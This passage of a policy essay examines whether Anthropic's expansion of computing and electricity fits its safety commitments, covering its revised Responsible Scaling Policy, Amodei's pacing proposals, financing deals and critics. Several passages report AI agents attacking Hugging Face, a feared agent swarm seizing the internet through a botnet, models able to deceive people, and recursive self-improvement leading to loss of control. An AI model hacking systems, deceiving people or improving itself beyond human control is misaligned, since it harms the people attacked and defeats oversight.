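Some evidence supports the second premise. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was built on "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain capability level, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards.

Other companies did adopt similar practices:

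- **Policies.** Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within a few months. By March 2026, 11 other companies had done so, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI.
- **Safeguards.** Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Some rivals have introduced similar ones, and Anthropic's example is OpenAI's GPT-5.
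- **Laws.** The frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU.

It is hard to know how much of this Anthropic caused. The British government asked leading AI companies to describe such policies before its safety summit in November 2023, and many companies made further commitments at a summit in Seoul the next year, so some of Anthropic's rivals would probably have published something anyway. But Anthropic deserves some credit, because it was the first company to publish such a framework and many others modeled theirs on it.

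This success doesn't show that influence requires gigawatts of electricity. Other companies started copying the policy in 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller and only just catching up with the best public models. Companies can copy a policy because it is useful or because governments like it, even if the company that wrote it isn't in the lead.

The practices that spread also had limited effects on the race. A company can publish a framework and install classifiers while training larger models as quickly as before, and none of the practices that rivals copied limits how much computing power they buy. Companies can therefore race to the top on these practices while racing to build more data centers, but the practices don't remove the danger that faster building creates.

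### Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

Under the original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place. On 24 February 2026, it replaced this with a set of plans it would follow regardless of what its competitors did and a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. For instance, strong protection against governments stealing models is now only a recommendation.

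The old promise always had an exception. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the next version, the company could do so if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards that it could weaken if others didn't follow, but it now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

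Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. First, it was often unclear whether a model had passed a danger threshold, so the evidence was too weak to persuade other companies or governments to act. Second, American politics had moved toward competition and growth. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone, since RAND considers security against the most capable attackers "currently not possible".

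Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and now publishes detailed reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also promises to try to match any better safeguard that a rival introduces at a similar cost. Williams and Freund welcome this promise as support for a race to the top. In April, Anthropic clarified that it might pause in other situations too. It says it "would strongly consider" pausing, which leaves it free not to.

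The new policy strengthens one part of the case for expansion. If a careful company that stops will lose its influence, Anthropic has more reason to secure its own computing power.

But it weakens the case for helping everyone. If one company paused while others continued, Anthropic warns, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. If that is right, a policy that gives those developers more electricity lets them set a faster pace. It also means that setting a good example, as the race to the top proposes, isn't enough to make them safer. In his January essay, excerpted in Lockwood's *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, Amodei had similarly expected the commercial race to intensify and thought that only legislation could solve the problem.

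The change could even start a race in the other direction. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more about their risks. They also argue that Anthropic's reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation, because regulation is the obvious answer to a problem that no company can solve alone. The same reasoning applies to electricity. If Anthropic can't hold itself to a higher standard than its competitors without falling behind, it should want the government to require that standard from every company that gets help with land, permits or power.

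### Are the electricity pledges part of a race to the top?

The promises to protect electricity customers don't fit a race to the top led by Anthropic, although several companies made them within a few weeks. Microsoft and OpenAI had made similar commitments the month before Anthropic did, and the companies that signed the White House pledge did not copy the most ambitious part of Anthropic's promise, on price increases.

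The pressure seems to have come from politicians and voters, who gave every developer a reason to promise something. These promises are good for customers, but developers would have made them even without a safety-focused company at the frontier.

Amodei's view of the opposition also suggests a more practical motive. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that AI companies should absorb the rate increases, but he saw hostility to data centers as "largely a symbol or outlet" for broader economic worries about AI. On that view, protecting customers from higher bills is fair but won't remove the main cause of the hostility. Many opponents would disagree, since they complain about water, noise and the bills themselves.

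The pledges might still start a race to the top if companies competed to improve them. Anthropic promises to try to match its rivals' better safeguards for AI, and it could make the same promise about electricity. It would then have to consider paying for power it orders but doesn't use, as the White House pledge requires.

### Is ordinary commercial interest a better explanation?

Anthropic sells access to its models, and it can't sell more than its data centers can supply. Almost any company in its position would ask for more electricity, whatever it thought about safety.

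Commercial interest also explains why Anthropic asked on behalf of the whole industry. Anthropic still rents much of its computing power. If cloud companies and data center developers can build more easily, they have more capacity to offer and Anthropic can negotiate better prices. It can benefit even if its share of the industry's computing power stays at 25 percent. The race to the top doesn't easily explain why the request covers the whole industry. National security might also explain it, if Anthropic sincerely believes that the country needs several strong AI companies.

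Others have reached similar conclusions about Anthropic as a whole. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay "reads as a positioning statement", although in it he warned about the trap of having trillions of dollars at stake. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, summarizes an argument that people should treat Anthropic like a normal frontier lab, partly because its unusual governance is unlikely to survive real pressure.

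Anthropic disagrees, saying on its Transparency Hub that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, helps protect its mission from short-term commercial pressure. The trust can appoint a majority of the board. That authority could matter a great deal in a crisis, but it gives the trust only indirect influence over what the company asks the government to do about power lines.

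Both explanations could be true. People at Anthropic may sincerely believe that the company's success makes AI safer, and so see no conflict between its revenue and its mission. That makes their motives hard to judge from speeches and essays. Decisions where the safer option is less profitable are more useful evidence.

| Evidence | If safety comes first | If profit comes first | What Anthropic has done |
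|---|---|---|---|
| Power tied to safety conditions | Supports conditions, even costly ones | Supports only conditions it already meets | Asked for power and safety rules separately |
| Help for less careful rivals | Tries to limit it | Accepts it if computing power gets cheaper | Sought help for every US developer |
| Use of new capacity | Reserves a published share for safety | Uses it for whatever earns the most | Reserved no share of the 50 GW |
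| Safety laws that bind Anthropic | Supports strict ones | Prefers weak ones | Started with disclosure rules, now wants stronger laws |

Anthropic's record on safety laws is the best evidence against a purely commercial explanation. It supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, though these required little change from it because it already published much of the information. Earlier, in 2024, it lobbied to weaken a stricter California bill, SB 1047, so that the state couldn't punish companies before they caused serious harm, arguing that nobody yet knew what the best safety practices were.

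Anthropic's position is now much tougher. The mandatory testing that Amodei called for in June would cover the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block Anthropic's own products if they failed, which could hurt the company a great deal. The rules wouldn't obviously give Anthropic an advantage over its main competitors, which are also large, even if small companies would find the tests harder to afford.

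The first row of the table suggests a direct test of whether Anthropic is motivated by safety. Anthropic could propose that federal land, faster permits and priority grid connections go only to developers that accept the testing Amodei recommends. That would be only modest evidence of a safety motive, because Anthropic probably expects its models to pass. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic also asked the government to withhold power from any developer that failed, and kept supporting the rule after one of its own models failed.

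## Can a developer call for slower AI and faster construction at once?

A developer can call for both if the slowdown is short. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks without announcing any change to its construction plans. But Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability, and a delay that long is hard to reconcile with rapid construction, because Anthropic has to pay for most of its computers whether it uses them or not, and whatever it builds during a slowdown lets it train much larger models afterward.

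### What Amodei has proposed

In June 2026, Amodei proposed mandatory testing, based on airplane regulation, for every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Under his proposal, the government could block only a model's *deployment*, so a developer could still train models of any size and build as many data centers as it liked. In an interview that month, Amodei apparently went further and said governments should be able to stop companies from building systems that are too dangerous, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026).

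In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for developers themselves to slow down. His first reason was that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

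He also said he hadn't supported a slowdown in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would have learned little about those dangers from studying them. Current models can do both, so extra time is more useful now.

His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
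2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei stressed that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He did want to limit computing power in China, though, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backed restrictions on selling the country advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

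On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarizes them as risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a new model can help build its successor, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further. The risk assessments and safety thresholds go beyond the June proposal because they could delay training as well as release.

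Anthropic has taken some of these steps on its own. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and it will wait longer if its security and alignment work isn't ready. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. A newly trained model that advances the frontier can't work on future models for 14 days, except on safety. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

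None of the five principles limits computing capacity, and no frontier developer appears to have proposed such a limit as part of pacing since September.

### How a company can slow training while it builds

Construction is a poor way to control the pace of AI from month to month. A developer can decide within days or weeks whether to start a training run, but Anthropic expects a large data center to take 18 to 24 months to build. Canceling a data center in November 2026 would have had little effect on AI until 2028, and would have been hard to reverse if Chinese developers had started to catch up. Postponing a training run takes effect at once, and the developer can start the run when it is ready.

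OpenAI has also paused while expanding. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) describes how the company stopped its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. She thinks the pause was expensive, but she criticizes OpenAI for later releasing Astra when outside testers couldn't tell whether it was safe.

Computers that aren't training a new model can do other work. Rodriguez points out that people could keep using today's models even if nobody built anything more powerful, and that businesses and scientists are still far from using them fully. Safety researchers also need computing power, because they have to run models to study them. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong with AI.

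Anthropic seems well placed to reassign its computers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company told investors it treats them as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and that customers want more than it can supply. During a six-week delay, it could presumably use many of the idle chips to serve customers.

Shifting computing from training to paying customers would be harder in a long slowdown. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing for paying customers and at least $5.9 billion on training, research and its own use of Claude. To shift all of that $5.9 billion to paying customers, it would need about three and a half times as much paid work. A slowdown wouldn't require shifting all of it, since safety research and small experiments would continue, but the more training Anthropic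 stopped, the more new customers it would need.

Large data centers may also make a slowdown easier to enforce. They are hard to hide, and inspectors could watch ten giant sites more easily than hundreds of small ones. But a building's size and electricity use don't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find out, inspectors would need to see the company's internal records, as embedded evaluators are meant to do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators haven't received the full employee-like access that the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

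Anthropic's computing is also spread out. The company rents from many suppliers and has built software that distributes work among four families of chips, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. This helps it avoid depending on one supplier, but it would make inspection harder.

### What happens when the slowdown ends?

The best objection to combining the two policies is that capacity keeps growing during a slowdown. If construction kept up with the roughly 65 percent annual growth in demand that EPRI found, developers would have about 6 percent more capacity after a six-week pause, which hardly matters. They would have 65 percent more after one year and 2.7 times as much after two. With newer chips, computing power would grow by even more than capacity.

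Developers could then train much larger models, and some of the delayed progress in AI might happen quickly. This could still be a good outcome if researchers had used the time to solve the main safety problems. Otherwise, companies would be strongly tempted to use their new computers. Amodei's fifth principle would require them to meet safety thresholds before going further, but it could restrain them only if governments made it law.

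Amodei's position on China makes it harder for him to treat construction as unrelated to the pace of AI. In June, he called US controls on chip exports a major contributor to America's lead, and he wants to tighten them. His position makes sense only if a shortage of computing power slows AI developers. A shortage of American data centers would slow American developers for the same reason.

Amodei can consistently want that shortage only in China, because he wants democracies to lead. But he is then relying on rules about training and release to offset an expansion that would otherwise speed up American AI progress. Congress has not passed those rules, and construction is already under way.

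### The $35 billion financing deal

Long-term contracts could make the rules harder to accept when they come. One of the largest deals became public on 9 June, when the investment firm Apollo (2026) announced that it was leading a $35 billion financing with Blackstone, another investment firm, to give Anthropic more than 1 GW of computing capacity at sites run by Fluidstack. The announcement came a day before the interview in which Amodei reportedly said governments should be able to stop dangerous systems.

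The chip company Broadcom set up the wider program, which is meant to supply more than 20 GW through 2028 to AI developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. If the rest cost as much per gigawatt as the first deal, it would take roughly $700 billion.

According to Tech Times, the lenders provide the $35 billion not to Anthropic but to a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this deal. That company buys the chips and related equipment and leases them to Anthropic, and the lenders expect to be repaid from the rent. Anthropic gets a gigawatt of computing without paying for it all in advance.

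Broadcom guarantees about $29 billion of the debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If Anthropic stops paying, the guarantee partly protects the lenders but not Broadcom. Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1 Reconstructed from the Record* reports that the chips are for data centers in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana.

Such arrangements are common for power plants, where lenders also rely on a customer's promise to pay for years. Tech Times argues that these arrangements make restraint harder with each new data center, because a slowdown would disrupt repayments and chip orders as well as research. But a slowdown would disrupt repayments only if Anthropic stopped paying rent, and it could keep paying for idle chips as long as it had enough money.

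### What does an idle gigawatt cost?

Suppose the deal provides exactly 1 GW for $35 billion, and Anthropic pays that amount in equal installments over five years, the length of its leases for Broadcom-related equipment. The rent would be $7 billion a year, or about $19 million a day. With 7 percent interest, it would be closer to $8.5 billion a year. Anthropic would also have to pay for the building.

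Switching the chips off would save little money. At $40 per megawatt-hour, electricity for a gigawatt of chips running all year costs about $350 million, or 5 percent of the rent.

The table compares this gigawatt with Anthropic's five largest computing deals, which Tom's Hardware estimates will cost $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. Both columns leave out interest and assume the computers are idle during the pause.

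| Length of pause | One leased gigawatt | Five largest deals |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | $0.8 billion | $12 billion |
| 90 days | $1.7 billion | $25 billion |
| One year | $7 billion | $103 billion |

The lost revenue could be larger than the rent. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing. If the idle gigawatt would have earned revenue at that average rate, leaving it unused for a year would cost the company nearly $15 billion in sales.

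Anthropic can afford a short pause. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz notes that the company had over $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. A six-week pause would use less than a tenth of this even if every computer in the five deals sat idle, and pacing would require idling far fewer. Idling them all for a year would use most of it.

Anthropic could reduce some of these costs in a longer slowdown. Its agreements with Musk's SpaceX account for about $37 billion of the $103 billion a year, and from early 2027 it can cancel them with 90 days' notice. It can't easily leave the other four. Under its Google and Amazon contracts, Anthropic owes a minimum regardless of use. So the heavily criticized gas-powered capacity in Memphis is part of what Anthropic could give up most easily.

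### Lenders, shareholders and rivals

The contracts put pressure on Anthropic even if every chip is busy. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. Its revenue will have to grow a great deal to cover $103 billion a year for computing, plus salaries and other expenses. Observer's *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) warns that Anthropic will be paying for idle computers if customers adopt AI more slowly than it expects. AI companies usually attract more customers by releasing better models, and pacing would delay those releases.

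Public shareholders may have less influence than one would expect. Anthropic's seven founders jointly own a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Outside investors therefore can't force the company to abandon a delay. But they can sell their shares, and a lower share price would make it more expensive to raise money and harder to keep employees whose pay depends on that price.

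Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. This reading is more worrying for anyone who wants a slowdown. A month later, Amodei called full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". The two positions are compatible if the plan is for AI to do most of the research while people stay in control, but even then the plan is close to what Amodei wants to prevent.

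Mowshowitz also took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic wouldn't slow down unilaterally beyond accepting evaluators. The six-week delay suggests he was too pessimistic. The delay is short compared with an extra year or two, but Amodei called it "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google didn't wait, and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

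### Have Anthropic's building plans changed?

Anthropic's reported spending plans have, if anything, grown. At the end of September, Reuters reported that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade, of which about 80 percent was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use (CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*). The later public prospectus lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, according to Mint. International Business Times UK cautions that published totals include different things, so the increase in actual plans may be much smaller than these figures suggest.

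Comparing individual suppliers avoids some of this problem. Between the draft that Reuters saw and the October prospectus, the maximum value of the SpaceX agreements rose from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion, and the minimum owed to Microsoft rose from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion. Anthropic may have negotiated parts of these increases before Amodei published his September essay, but it evidently didn't buy less in response to its own call for pacing.

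The company is also taking more direct control of its computing capacity. Under a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, partners supply the land and power and run the data centers day to day, while Anthropic leases the capacity itself. This reduces its dependence on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell rival models. It could also make a slowdown more expensive, because a company with its own long leases has fewer ways to return unused capacity to a supplier.

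The postponed training run doesn't seem to have delayed any of this. The Microsoft commitment was due to start in November, when pretraining would have begun, and Anthropic expected the full SpaceX capacity in December.

### What the critics say about construction

Most critics of Amodei's proposals say little about data centers. They disagree about who, if anyone, should control the pace of AI.

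Representative Ro Khanna wants to ban AI that improves itself to the point where people lose control, according to Common Dreams. Amodei's position on full recursive self-improvement is close to this, but he proposes a waiting period instead of a ban. Khanna doesn't mention construction in his quoted response.

Karpf opposes letting the industry police itself and doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent, because they would either be paid by people invested in the company or hope for a better-paid job there. He compares the arrangement to the energy company Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop Enron's fraud. He argues that bank supervisors can do similar work only because the law gives them power.

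That is a good reason to make the evaluators mandatory. But Karpf is too harsh to say Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. The September essay already called on governments to require evaluators at other companies, and in November Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

Other critics think even mandatory rules would be too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's November proposal would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating". Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI liked the essay but judges Anthropic by its lobbying. He says the only federal bill it has supported would have restricted the government's ability to block dangerous models. If he is right, Anthropic has firmly committed to building while its lobbying has worked against the rules meant to keep that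 construction safe.

In The Blaze, Czerniawski opposes any compulsory slowdown for different reasons. He argues that large companies can absorb the cost of regulation more easily than new competitors, and he attributes the summer's incidents to failures engineers can fix, such as badly configured test environments. "If Amodei wants to slow down, he can", he writes. "The rest of us should keep building." He means building AI, and his column doesn't discuss data centers.

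President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. If neither government cooperates, the second and third steps of his plan are unlikely to succeed, and pacing may be limited to the delays companies are willing to pay for.

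Of these critics, Senator Sanders has the clearest position on construction. His response to the September essay was about pausing AI, but he has separate bills that would pause advanced AI development and stop new data centers. Together, the bills would largely prevent capacity from building up during a slowdown. They would also mean giving up the benefits Amodei expects from expansion, including more computing power for safety research and for the people who already use AI.
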